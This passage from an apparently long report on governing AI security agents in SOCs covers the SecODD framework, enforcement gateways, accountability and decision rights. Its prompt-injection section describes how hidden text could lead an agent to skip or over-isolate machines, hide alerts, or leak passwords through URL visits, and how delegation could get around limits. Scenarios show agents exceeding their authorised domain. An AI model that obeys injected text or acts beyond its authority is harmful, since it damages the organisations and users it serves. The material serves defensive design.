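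The five action classes do not cover which machines an agent may touch or when, so the matrix leaves those limits to whoever fills in each row. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), from South Korea's National Security Research Institute and Soongsil University, builds these limits into the definition of the boundary. It adapts the operational design domain of self-driving cars to AI agents that defend networks. The aim is for an organisation to be able to establish, when an agent acts, whether it had authorised the action, whether a qualified person could have intervened in time, and whether staff could undo the action and reconstruct it from records.

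The framework was tested on two written scenarios, not in a working SOC. The exercise shows that the rules can give definite answers about an incident, but it didn't test whether SOCs that follow them have fewer incidents.

The formal definition is short:

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A is the set of asset classes, T the time windows, D the data sensitivity levels and P the possible responses. The product A × T × D × P contains every combination of one item from each set, and the organisation authorises a subset of them. For example, three asset classes, three time windows, three sensitivity levels and five responses give 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 135 combinations to allow or forbid.

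A set of permitted combinations can express rules that four separate lists cannot, although the lists would be simpler. Suppose a company wants its agent to isolate workstations at any hour but test servers only at night. A list of permitted machines (workstations, test servers) and a list of permitted times (day, night) would also let the agent isolate test servers during the day. With a set of combinations, the company can permit the other three and exclude that one.

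Kang and colleagues give a sample domain for a large organisation's SOC. The agent may observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate single machines, but only on test and development machines and low-sensitivity data, and outside periods of maintenance or migration. Any action that affects a customer-facing service requires approval from two people. The agent may never revoke every user's credentials at once. These limits are more cautious than the invented company's plan, since an accounts clerk's workstation is in everyday business use and would probably fall outside the sample domain.

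The domain can also widen temporarily. The agent might be allowed to isolate a production machine that is normally off limits if there is a severe sign of ransomware and fresh proof that nobody has tampered with the systems involved. This exception is useful because delay does the most harm during an outbreak. It also gives attackers a reason to fake both signals, since doing so would gain them the wider authority. A company that adopts the rule should keep its caps in force during the exception.

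SecODD has four control states, which describe how the agent is operating at a given moment, and three tiers, which set the organisation's obligations.

| Control state | What the agent does | Tier and obligations |
|---|---|---|
| s0, advisory | Proposes actions for a person to ratify | T1: ordinary AI governance |
| s1, reversible automated | Takes actions that staff can roll back within a set time | T2: risk assessment, logging, rollback, safety updates and a way to override the agent |
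| s2, high-impact automated | Takes serious actions that someone authorised in advance, with a mandatory review afterwards | T3: the strictest controls, including independent validation, financial responsibility and reports to a registry |
| s3, halt | Stops, with its authority cut to a minimum | No tier of its own |

An alarm, a person's override or a failed software update can change an agent's state. The invented company's agent would normally operate in state s1 for workstations and drop to s0 for servers.

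### A migration that looks like ransomware

In the first scenario, an approved bulk migration is renaming huge numbers of files on a critical application server. Ransomware also renames files as it encrypts them, so a T2 agent that sees the activity isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes a service principal, which is an account that software uses to sign in to other systems. This cuts off a service that customers use.

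Kang and colleagues then audit the incident. The agent fails the check on its operating domain because the organisation never wrote the migration window into that domain. It passes the other three checks: the records are complete, a person could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback works. Most of the responsibility falls on the organisation, which failed to connect the agent to its calendar of planned changes, but the supplier and the infrastructure provider also bear some.

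That result shows that a reversible action can still harm customers. The rollback passed and they still lost service, because a rollback limits how long an outage lasts but cannot prevent it.

The scenario also shows that the framework's tiers can be ambiguous. The agent is supposed to operate at s1, where everything it does is quickly reversible, but it freezes a service principal on a critical workload, which Kang and colleagues give as an example of an s2 action. By their definitions, it may have exceeded its tier as well as its domain. If the framework's designers can place one action in two tiers, a SOC manager in a hurry probably will too, so a company should assign each action to a tier by name rather than rely on the general descriptions.

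One proposed remedy is for the agent to only give advice whenever information about planned changes is missing. Another is to require two independent signs of ransomware before the agent contains anything. A third is for the organisation to suspend the agent's authority over a class of critical system after repeated false alarms on that class.

The second remedy works only if the signs are independent. A migration that renames files will also read and write far more data than usual, so those two signs would appear together for an innocent reason. An unknown program or a ransom note would be better evidence of an attack.

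Falling back to advice also carries a risk, because real ransomware can strike during a migration. An attacker who strikes at random would hit a four-hour weekly window about one time in 42, which most companies could accept, but an intruder who has read the change calendar can choose to strike then. The company should therefore restrict who can see the calendar and apply the fallback only to the machines that are changing, so the agent can still act on the rest.

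### Where the two schemes disagree

The matrix and SecODD agree about isolating an ordinary machine, but not about much else.

| Action | Security Autonomy Matrix | SecODD |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one ordinary computer | Write | Reversible, T2 |
| Freeze a service principal on a critical system | Write | High-impact, T3 |
| Quarantine a file or other data | Delete | High-impact, T3 |
| Run a playbook after an analyst signs off | L2, supervised | Advisory, T1 |
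| Email a customer | Send | No category |

The main difference between the matrix and SecODD is how they account for damage, as the frozen service principal shows. The matrix classifies an action by its operation alone, so whoever sets the level has to consider the damage separately. A busy team could copy "write, L3" from its workstation row into a row for service principals and miss that freezing a service principal can stop a business. SecODD includes the damage in the category, which makes this mistake harder to make.

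Both schemes are strict about quarantine, but for different reasons. The matrix restricts it because recovery needs a saved copy, while SecODD does so because the business may depend on the data. Quarantining a worthless file would still count as a delete in the matrix, though a company could safely allow it at a high level.

The playbook awaiting sign-off is the more worrying case. SecODD groups it with agents that only give advice, so it carries the lightest obligations. But unlike those agents, it usually has working credentials already. The matrix separates the two, placing the playbook at L2 and advice-only agents at L1. A company that uses SecODD should apply the T2 requirements to any agent with live credentials, even if a person approves everything it does.

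The schemes work well together because the matrix lists more of what an agent can do, including sending and spending, and SecODD specifies the machines and times where it may act. Where they differ on an action, the stricter rule is the safer default until the SOC has its own evidence.

### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

Limits on what the agent may do without approval have to be enforced by software that the model cannot change. A model will usually follow an instruction such as "never isolate a server", but if it doesn't, the endpoint product will still carry out the model's order to isolate one.

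The company should first give the agent its own account so that staff can tell its actions from an analyst's. An agent that works in several workflows needs a separate account for each. For example, if the isolation agent also cleans up phishing email, a single account could let it erase messages while investigating an endpoint alert, where nobody meant it to erase anything. The software that starts the workflow should choose the account, because an agent that can choose will have the permissions of all of them.

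Each account should have only the permissions its workflow needs. Products often make this difficult. If the endpoint product has one isolation permission that covers all 5,300 machines, the agent's account can isolate servers even if the standard prohibits it.

A gateway can enforce the remaining limits. It is a program between the agent and its tools that checks every request and forwards only those that comply. The gateway holds the credentials for the isolation tool, and the agent has no access to them. It should also verify the agent's claims, for example by checking the company's inventory when the agent describes a machine as a workstation. Because the gateway is ordinary code with fixed rules, a reviewer can check it in advance, as they would a playbook.

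A gateway is only as accurate as its records, though. If someone has turned an old workstation into a department's file server without updating the inventory, the gateway will let the agent isolate that machine. Attackers will also target the gateway, as Kang and colleagues warn about guardrails in general.

Delegation is another way around a boundary. Suppose the isolation agent may isolate workstations, while a separate maintenance agent may shut down servers to install updates. If the isolation agent asks the maintenance agent to shut down the payment server, the server goes offline, although nobody gave the isolation agent any power over servers. To prevent this, the gateway should allow a delegated action only if both agents have authority for it. If A is the set of actions that the requesting agent may take and B the set that the acting agent may take, the permitted set is

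A ∩ B

which means the actions in both sets. Here it is empty, so the request fails. For this to work, each request has to carry a record of who started it, in a form that the agents cannot alter.

In one popular design, a coordinating agent hands out work to specialists and has no tools of its own. Under the rule, its set A would be empty, so it could delegate nothing. The company would have to record which actions the coordinator may request and treat those as its authority.

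### Why read-only access still carries risk

De La Cruz and colleagues argue that even an agent that can only read data needs boundaries, using the query language for Microsoft's security logs as an example. An ordinary query in that language changes nothing, but one written by an AI can still expose private data, run up costs or slow the system. It can also produce a misleading answer, for example by relying on outdated information about threats.

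Search costs are easy to underestimate. Suppose the invented company stores 20 gigabytes of logs a day and pays $5 for each terabyte it searches. Searching one day of logs costs 10 cents. The same search without a time limit covers a year of logs and costs $36.50. At 220 searches a day, the daily bill would be $22 with the one-day limit and about $8,000 without it.

De La Cruz and colleagues propose a query broker, a gateway for searches. When an analyst wants to investigate a suspicious scheduled task, the AI first writes a plan, which cannot run. The system then finds an approved query template and a current description of the tables, and fills in the details. The broker checks the finished query for permissions, time range, row limit and sensitive fields. It can approve, change or reject the query, or refer it to a person. Only an approved query reaches the logs, through a read-only account.

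This design has a test plan, but there is no production evidence yet that it works. The proposed standard for the first offline stage requires that at least 95% of the queries fit the actual tables, that every query have its required time limit, and that the broker block every unsafe request the testers plant.

Limits on reading can also hide an attack. If the broker allows 30 days of logs and the intruder arrived 40 days ago, the search comes back empty. Most of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested treated empty searches as a sign of safety, and an agent could easily make the same mistake here. The broker should flag when it has shortened a search or cut off the results, and the agent should pass the alert to an analyst if the missing data could matter.

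De La Cruz and colleagues exclude isolating devices and disabling accounts from their design because those actions can do more damage and need separate governance. But the same principle applies to those actions: the AI proposes an action, and other software decides whether it happens.

### Text that an attacker wrote

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is analyzing as one stream of text. A command hidden in a malicious file's name reaches the model in the same form as the operator's order to investigate an alert. Developers can mark which part is evidence and train the model to ignore commands inside it. This makes attacks harder, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will never follow a command in a filename.

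A SOC agent reads text from outsiders in nearly every investigation, because its job is to study what attackers leave behind. The dependable protection is to limit what the agent can do if it obeys instructions in that text. Any agent that reads such text should default to L2 or lower for actions where mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. If the company wants a higher level, it should set tighter limits on what the agent can do.

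An attacker could use hidden text to make the company's agent isolate too few machines or too many. If the text passed off a malicious file as an approved update, the agent might leave the machine connected. The alert would stay in the analysts' queue, and the company would lose about an hour. If the agent could also close alerts, the same text could hide the attack completely. The attacker could also instruct the agent to isolate every machine in the finance department, but the hourly cap would limit the damage to $8,000, the same as for a faulty detection rule.

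Reading is harder to contain. An injected instruction could make the agent search for passwords in logs unrelated to the alert. If the agent then visits an address on the attacker's server with a stolen password in it, the attacker receives the password. Visiting an unknown web page can therefore send data out as well as read it. The company can have the agent check addresses against a stored list of known threats instead of visiting them.

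An attacker can also exploit an AI tool's authority by using the tool directly. In October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's account in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), they had already compromised one engineer's computer by 20 October, when they used it and an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. They stole the money nine days later.

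Neither Binance's account nor later commentary mentions prompt injection, and the tool was not necessarily a security agent. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that everything except the AI tool was conventional, including the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. The case still matters for SOC agents, which often have access to more machines than any one employee does. A gateway that checks only whether a request came from an approved AI tool will also forward requests from an attacker using that tool. It should also check who is using the tool and whether that person could take the action without it.

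### The isolation agent's boundary in full

The company can now write down what its agent may do. The table gives the starting levels, which later evidence could raise or lower.

| Action | Class and level | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Search endpoint, sign-in and email-delivery logs | Read, L3 | Last 30 days, 10,000 rows per search, no email contents |
| Pay for those searches | Spend, L3 | $100 a day |
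| Add notes to a case | Write, L4 | Cannot change anyone else's notes |
| Isolate an ordinary workstation | Write, L3 | All five conditions below |
| Isolate any other machine | Write, L2 | A person approves each request, or one batch in an outbreak |
| Reconnect a machine | Write, L2 | A person approves each request |
| Close an alert or disable an account | Write, L1 | Recommends only |
| Message anyone outside the SOC | Send, L1 | Drafts only |
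| Kill a process, or quarantine or erase a file | Delete, L1 | Recommends only |

The AI may isolate a workstation without approval, but it needs approval to reconnect one. A wrong isolation costs about $400, whereas a wrong reconnection lets an intruder back onto the network. An intruder would also have a strong motive to hide instructions for the AI to reconnect the workstation.

The agent may isolate a workstation alone, at any hour, if the gateway confirms that:

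- The inventory lists the machine as one of 4,940 ordinary workstations. The other 60 belong to the SOC and the help desk, which need them to reverse mistakes, or run a job that other people depend on.
- Endpoint protection has an open alert on that machine.
- The agent, after investigating, puts the probability of an attack at 10% or more.
- The change calendar is up to date and shows no planned change that affects the machine.
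- The isolation would not exceed five workstations in the incident or ten in any 60 minutes.

If any condition fails, or the gateway cannot check it, the request goes to a person. The agent has no other route to the isolation tool and cannot use another agent to take actions it is not permitted to take itself.

The probability is the weakest of these checks because the agent reports it and the gateway cannot verify it. A model that has followed hidden instructions can report any probability. The other four conditions rely on records that the agent cannot edit, and the most important of them is the open alert. Without that condition, a sentence in one email could make the agent isolate the finance director's computer even though nothing suspicious had happened on it. An attacker could still trigger a real alert there first, but that takes more work and leaves more evidence.

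In the earlier example of the accounts employee's alert, the agent searches the logs, finds that the script contacted an unknown address, estimates a 60% chance of an attack, and requests isolation of the workstation. The gateway confirms that the workstation is in the inventory, that there is an open alert, and that there are no planned changes and no other isolations that day, then sends the order. The agent then finds that someone has used the employee's password on a file server and requests isolation of the server too. The gateway holds that request and pages the analyst on call, who has to decide whether stopping the intruder is worth cutting off everyone who uses the server.

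## Accountability and decision rights

A standard that says only "the SOC is responsible for the agent" doesn't specify what each party must do after a mistake. Suppose the on-call analyst approves an AI agent's request to isolate a file server because a sign-in looks like the work of someone with a stolen password. The sign-in turns out to be the employee working from a second computer. Two hundred people lose a morning's work, and a customer's order goes out late. The analyst approved the isolation, an engineer maintains the agent, the CISO put it into service, and the company may owe the customer money.

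### Operating, maintaining, answering and paying

Organisations often use "responsible" for four different things.

| | What it involves | Who, at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Watching the agent and deciding its requests | Analysts on shift, under the SOC manager |
| Upkeep | Keeping its rules, connections and records in working order | Detection engineering lead |
| Accountability | Explaining its actions to the board and getting problems fixed | CISO |
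| Legal liability | Paying compensation or a penalty | Usually the company, but a court or regulator decides |

Several people can operate an agent together, but accountability works better with one person, because two accountable people can each assume the other is dealing with a problem.

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), optional advice for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, makes a similar split. An agent that spans business and technical work gets an accountable owner, typically from the business, and a separate responsible owner, typically from IT. A system owner oversees any workflow that uses several agents. But the guidance also lists 15 duties for an "agent owner", from training staff to enforcing data rules, which leaves much of the upkeep with the accountable person. It limits each owner to between three and five agents by default,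 probably because one person could not perform all these duties for dozens of agents.

The company's standard can assign operation, upkeep and accountability, but it does not bind a customer who sues. Making the CISO accountable to the board does not give the CISO a duty to the customer, and naming the vendor as accountable does not release the company from liability. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else shares the fault.

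Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) calls responsibility for an AI that acts on its own an untested legal question. Lawyers disagree about whether negligence law, which makes people pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, is adequate for such cases. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the possibility that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. A careful company might then owe nothing to the people its agent harmed. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors could instead take an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

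### How responsibility scatters

Camilotti, in *AI Governance in the SOC*, asks who made the decision when an AI isolates a critical system over a false alarm at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. At the invented company, six parties could have contributed:

- The company never updated its inventory, so the gateway treated a department's file server as an ordinary workstation.
- The SOC supervisor had left one inexperienced analyst on the night shift.
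- The model maker had released a new version that rates the same evidence as more suspicious.
- The security vendor had adopted that version without telling its customers.
- The managed service provider, an outside firm that helps to monitor alerts, saw the isolation but had no permission to reverse it.
- The cloud provider delivered the sign-in logs two hours late, so the agent never saw the record that explained the activity.

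Each of the six could truthfully point to the other five. Camilotti describes the same pattern inside companies, where the board believes the CISO owns the problem and the CISO believes the legal department covered it when reviewing the vendor's agreement.

*CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026) reports on a survey by Fastly, which sells network and security services and employs Erwin as its CISO. The survey found that 73% of organisations hold the CISO ultimately accountable for a breach. IT operations teams help manage incidents at 69% of organisations and cybersecurity teams at 64%, and engineers outside both may do the repair. Only 43% said that ownership was clear, and another 43% said that it was not. Half of the organisations classed as "AI-first" lacked clear accountability structures, against 23% of the rest. This comparison can't show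 that AI caused the confusion, since companies that adopt new tools quickly may also be slower to write rules.

Using several agents makes the cause of a mistake harder to find. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies in several countries, describes a payment that goes wrong after one agent plans it, another retrieves the data and a third carries it out. It notes that each agent works within a limited scope and that fragmented logs then obscure which component or design choice was at fault.

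### The analyst who clicked "approve"

When the cause of an accident is hard to find, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage of them. The title compares people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the summary by the ethnography organisation EPIC, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator." An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car. They had limited control over the automated systems but risked taking the blame anyway.

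The analyst who approved the file server's isolation is in a similar position. The analyst did not control which evidence the screen showed, how the agent calculated its 60%, or how many other requests arrived that night. If the company disciplines the analyst and changes nothing else, the next analyst will probably approve the same request.

When an analyst approves an AI's proposed action and it turns out badly, one way to tell whether the analyst or the design of the approval step was at fault is to show five other analysts the same screen for the same amount of time, without telling them how the case ended. If most of them also approve, the SOC manager should answer for the design. If most refuse, perhaps because the case notes contained a reason to, the original analyst should answer for not reading them. Five colleagues are a small sample, and they may want to protect one another, but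 this is still fairer than a judgement by people who know the outcome. Excusing every analyst would be a mistake, because an approver who is never held accountable has little reason to read the case.

Vendors may also cite the analyst's check to protect themselves from liability. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves. The ruling is only weak evidence of how a court would treat a security vendor, because it concerned statements to the public and an analyst is a trained employee.

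### A record of role, authority, duty and evidence

SecODD, the framework that adapts self-driving rules to cyber defence, has a record for setting out each party's part before anything goes wrong. For an actor x, Kang and colleagues write

RADE(x) = ⟨r, A, D, E⟩

where r is the actor's role, A what it has the authority to do, D its duties, and E the evidence that it must be able to produce. They fill in the record for three actors.

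| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation (SOC supervisor) | Call for a person to take over; put the agent into a safe state; suspend its tier | Write and version the operating domain; approve high-impact actions; rehearse overrides and rollbacks | Versions of the domain; logs of approvals, drills and safe-state orders |
| AI security vendor | Issue safety-critical updates; flag drift in performance; withdraw playbooks | Validate the conditions in which the product works; disclose known limits; meet update deadlines | Model and policy versions; proof of updates; reports from simulated attacks and shadow-mode tests |
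| Managed service provider | Trigger a report to the registry; hold back actions that await approval | Monitor to the agreed standard; preserve logs; cooperate with investigations | Escalation log; service reports; incident statements; handover of evidence |

The record shows mismatches between duties and authority. In the Sunday example, the managed service provider had a duty to monitor the agent but no authority to reconnect a machine, which anyone who read across its row would have noticed. A company that outsources its night shift should add to that row the power to stop the agent and the means to prove that somebody was monitoring it.

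The first row, however, treats the organisation and its SOC supervisor as one actor, even though Kang and colleagues say elsewhere that the organisation authorises the agent and the supervisor oversees it. A supervisor who must rehearse rollbacks but has no budget for the overtime could take the blame for a decision made two levels higher. The company should give the organisation and the supervisor separate rows, and add rows for the model maker and the cloud provider, which the three samples leave out.

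### The apportionment formula

After an incident, Kang and colleagues use a formula to structure the question of how much the deploying organisation has to answer for:

L = α × 1[action outside the domain] + β × (1 − P) + γ × 1[safe harbour violated]

The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Whoever sets the policy chooses the weights α, β and γ, which are each zero or more.

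- **Domain:** The α term counts in full if the agent acted outside its authorised operating domain, and otherwise not at all.
- **Intervention:** P is the probability that a qualified person would override the agent within a set time. The less likely that was, the larger the β term.
- **Due care:** The "safe harbour" is a set of seven conditions: a declared domain, human authorisation and review, independent testing, tamper-evident logs, prompt updates, rehearsed overrides and rollbacks, and incident reports. A material failure of any one adds γ. Meeting all seven is evidence of due care and gives no legal immunity.

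Kang and colleagues describe L as a measurement model, not a damages function. Each term corresponds to something an auditor can inspect: the written domain, the log of who acknowledged what, and the file of due-care evidence. The formula therefore helps organise an investigation, but it couldn't sensibly be used to calculate a payment. No term measures the harm, so L would be the same whether five people or 5,000 were locked out.

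The word "apportionment" is also slightly misleading, because L is a single figure for the deployer, and the other actors' parts come from comparing their records with what they did.

Kang and colleagues would estimate P from acknowledgement logs, tests of whether the override works, and proof that someone was on call. A SOC would get a better estimate from drills in which the agent is set up to be wrong than from simply counting past overrides, because people have few reasons to override an agent that is usually right.

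### The lockout, worked through

The second scenario involves an agent that protects passwords and other credentials. Someone has wrongly given it the power to revoke the credentials of every user in the organisation. During maintenance, a server's clock drifts. Many sign-in codes depend on the time, so the codes on employees' phones stop matching the server's and a burst of sign-ins fails. The agent mistakes this for credential stuffing, an attack that tries stolen passwords in bulk, and locks everyone out before alerting a person.

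The audit finds no signal to tell the agent about the maintenance, no test of what it would do if clocks drifted, a late escalation and no cap on how many accounts it could affect. The action fell outside the domain, and nobody could have stopped it in time. Take α = 0.4, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 as purely illustrative weights, and suppose that P was 0.1. Then

L = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.76

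In the earlier scenario, where a file migration looked like ransomware, the agent also acted outside its domain, but a person could have overridden it. If P were 0.9, L would be 0.44.

Kang and colleagues apply the first two terms to the lockout. A strict auditor could add the third, because the late escalation and the missing test both look like failures to meet the safe-harbour conditions. L would then be 0.96, and the lack of timely human control would count twice.

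Under the proposed remedies, the agent would lose the power to revoke everyone's credentials. The SOC supervisor and the person who runs the identity system would both have to approve serious actions on accounts. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent would only give advice or stop altogether, and the SOC would use narrower measures, such as slowing sign-ins or blocking particular sources. These remedies seem right whatever the value of L.

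### Who sets the weights, and is the deployer overloaded?

Kang and colleagues give no values for the weights and say that each sector must calibrate them with data from shadow mode, drills and real incidents. Such data can show how often people intervene in time, but not how much blame a late intervention deserves compared with a badly written domain, because that is a value judgement.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. With the weights above, the migration scores 0.44, and an incident in which the agent stayed inside its domain but P was only 0.1 scores 0.36. If α falls to 0.2 and β rises to 0.6, the scores become 0.26 and 0.54. A company that chose its weights after the incidents could therefore make either one look worse, so someone with no stake in the agent should set them beforehand.

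The formula also gives the deployer a reason to declare a broad domain. If the organisation in the lockout scenario had declared that its agent could revoke credentials during maintenance, the α term would not apply and L would fall from 0.76 to 0.36. The independent tests might have shown that the broad domain was unsafe. Ignoring them would add γ and bring L to 0.56, which is still below 0.76. Declaring a broad, untested domain stops lowering L only if γ is at least as large as α.

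It makes sense to start with the deployer, which decides to switch the agent on, knows its own maintenance calendar, and controls how many people are on shift. The β term also helps protect analysts because it treats a missed override as a matter of staffing and design. Singapore's government framework for AI agents is similar in that deployers remain accountable but should consider how to allocate responsibility among the other companies involved, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

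L does not account for a vendor that hid a defect. Suppose the vendor in the lockout scenario knew that clock drift caused errors in its product and told nobody. The deployer's score would still be 0.76, and a board that saw only that number would conclude that its own staff were mostly to blame. The hypothetical company would do better to report the three findings separately, alongside the vendor's record, and publish no total.

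### Who may decide what

A decision right is the recognised power of a named role to make a given decision. Coyne (2026), in *The CISO's New Liability Problem*, recommends that organisations formalise these rights before deploying an agent, including who may approve it and at what level of autonomy. The invented company could adopt these:

| Decision | Who may make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
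| Approve first use | CISO | Internal audit has checked the test results, and someone has accepted the residual risk |
| Widen authority | CISO only | The same, and never beyond the board's tolerances |
| Narrow authority | Any SOC analyst or manager, the detection engineering lead or the chief operating officer | Takes effect at once; the CISO reviews it by the next working day |
| Accept residual risk | Chief operating officer, or the board if the risk exceeds its tolerances | In writing, for at most a year |
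| Stop the agent | Anyone on shift in the SOC or at the help desk | No permission needed |
| Restart the agent | SOC manager, or the CISO if the agent caused harm | Someone has found the cause; authority no wider than before |
| Change the model | CISO, at the detection engineering lead's request | New tests first |

The chief operating officer accepts the residual risk (the harm that remains possible after all precautions) because the operating departments lose work when the agent is wrong. This also keeps the CISO from being blamed for outages that the business chose to risk. Erwin similarly says that when an organisation has put off dealing with a known risk, its board should ask who accepted that risk.

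Changing the model counts as widening even if the permissions stay the same, because the new model may use them differently. This is a problem for urgent security updates, which SecODD says deployers should install by the vendor's deadline. The company can install such an update immediately and require approval for every isolation until the tests are complete.

### Why many may narrow and only one may widen

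Suppose six managers could each widen the agent's authority, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad proposal. Someone who asked all of them in turn would get a yes with probability

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

With one decision-maker, the probability stays at 10%. For narrowing, the same arithmetic helps the company. If each of six people has a 50% chance of noticing a fault, at least one will notice it about 98% of the time, and that person can act without finding someone more senior. People who work together tend to make the same mistakes, so the real differences would be smaller, but in the same direction.

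Restricting the agent needlessly also costs money. If each of the six has a 2% chance of needlessly stopping the agent in a given month, a needless stop will happen in about 11% of months. On the earlier figures, a working day without the agent costs about $18,000, mostly because real attacks wait longer for an analyst. Wrongly isolating the payment server once costs $150,000, about as much as eight days without the agent. A needless stop is also easy to see and reverse, while excess authority can go unnoticed until the agent misuses it.

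The agent's authority could keep shrinking and never be restored, because people complain about wrong isolations but not about missed attacks. The CISO therefore has to review each reduction promptly and either confirm it or restore the earlier authority. An intruder using an analyst's stolen account could also stop the agent before attacking, so every stop should page the SOC manager.

Software may also narrow the agent's authority. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends automatically restricting an agent that behaves unexpectedly. It would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and it leaves designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval.

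### Conflicts of interest, night shifts and turnover

Most people who ask for the AI to have wider authority stand to gain from it. The SOC manager may have promised to cut overtime, the vendor may charge more for autonomous features, and a managed service provider may have a contract that rewards fast responses. Their evidence may still be sound, but the person who makes the request should not approve it or be the only one to test the evidence. The CISO can have a conflict too, for example if a bonus depends on response times, so internal audit checks the evidence before the CISO decides.

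An agent may need a decision about isolating a server at night, when the CISO is asleep. The on-call analyst can approve the isolation without widening the agent's limits, because those limits already allow it with human approval. This matters in an outbreak, when a tired team might otherwise widen the limits and forget to restore them. If the CISO is on holiday, one named deputy holds the power to widen the limits, and the CISO doesn't use it until the deputy hands it back. Coyne suggests an exercise in which an agent does something unauthorised. If the team needs more than a minute to say who owns the response, it has found a gap in accountability.

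Decision rights should belong to roles, so that they remain in place when someone resigns, but the record also needs the current holder's name and phone number. Digital NSW asks agencies to have a process for changing an agent's owner. At the invented company, a new CISO would have 30 days to read the agent's record and accept it in writing. If the post is empty and there is no deputy, or if the new CISO has not accepted the record within 30 days, the agent would need approval for every isolation. Without this rule, the agent could keep acting for years on the judgement of someone who has left.

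### What vendor contracts should settle

According to Camilotti, vendors' contracts assign liability to the deployer. The invented company should at least know how much of a loss it could recover. Suppose its vendor charges $120,000 a year and limits its own liability to one year's fees. If a faulty rule from the vendor isolated 3,000 workstations, the company would lose $1.2 million and recover at most $120,000. The hourly cap on isolations protects the company far better than the contract, because it limits the loss from the same fault to $8,000.

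A vendor can reasonably refuse to pay for mistakes in a customer's inventory or maintenance calendar, which it cannot check. A fairer clause would divide liability by duty, with the vendor paying for defective updates and for limits it knew about but did not disclose, and the customer paying for errors in its own records. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* summarises similar advice to clarify how risk and obligations are divided with outside parties such as model developers.

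Camilotti also recommends terms on model updates, retraining schedules and reports of declining performance. For example, the company might ask for 30 days' notice of a new model and the right to keep the old one while it tests. The vendor can promise this only if the model maker gives it similar notice, so the company should also ask about the vendor's contract with the model maker. For urgent fixes, the vendor could give same-day notice, and the company would fall back to approvals.

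The contract should give the company access to logs that show the model version, what the agent read, what it requested and what happened next. It should set a deadline for delivering them after an incident, perhaps 24 hours, and preserve access after the contract ends, since a lawsuit may come years later. Contracts with the managed service provider and the cloud provider need matching terms, or the record will be incomplete where their systems were involved. A small customer may not get all this from a large vendor. If the customer can't find out when the model changes, it should keep the agent at a level where a person approves each isolation.

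### What security chiefs personally risk

Coyne cites a survey by the software company Splunk in which 78% of CISOs worried about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. Two American cases explain much of the concern, although neither involved an AI agent.

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016, when hackers took the personal information of 57 million users. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons* (2026), Sullivan and others paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for honest researchers, asked them to keep quiet, and hid the breach from regulators and Uber's new management. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing justice and concealing a felony, not of failing to prevent the breach, and an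 appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025.

The other case began in 2023, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, over what they had told investors about security. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let a narrow set of fraud claims proceed against Brown. The SEC dropped those in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case, so it offers other CISOs only limited reassurance.

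Both cases concerned what security chiefs disclosed, which suggests that a CISO who records an agent's risks honestly and reports its failures is in less danger than one who hides them. Records can still be used against the people who wrote them. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports industry fears that the SEC's approach would discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses. Written decision rights and ownership protect a CISO, as Coyne argues, but only if somebody acts on what is recorded. A document showing that the CISO knew of a fault and left the agent running would help the other side.

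According to Coyne, no court had decided a major lawsuit over an executive's liability for an autonomous agent's actions as of September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI cybersecurity war has a new front line star* that NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, puts responsibility on the board rather than the CISO and can bar a chief executive from the role. In Fastly's survey, 94% of companies were changing their policies on CISO liability. Some were giving the board a larger part and defining roles more clearly, while others were adding legal protection, which, as Erwin points out, does not patch any systems.

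## Human approval and how well it works

The invented company's agent can isolate an ordinary workstation without approval, but a person has to approve every server isolation and every reconnection. That rule protects the company only if someone answers each request in time and refuses the bad ones. A SOC can have a good average response time even if requests at night wait for an hour. In experiments, people approve a large share of bad requests.

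### Approval, supervision and review

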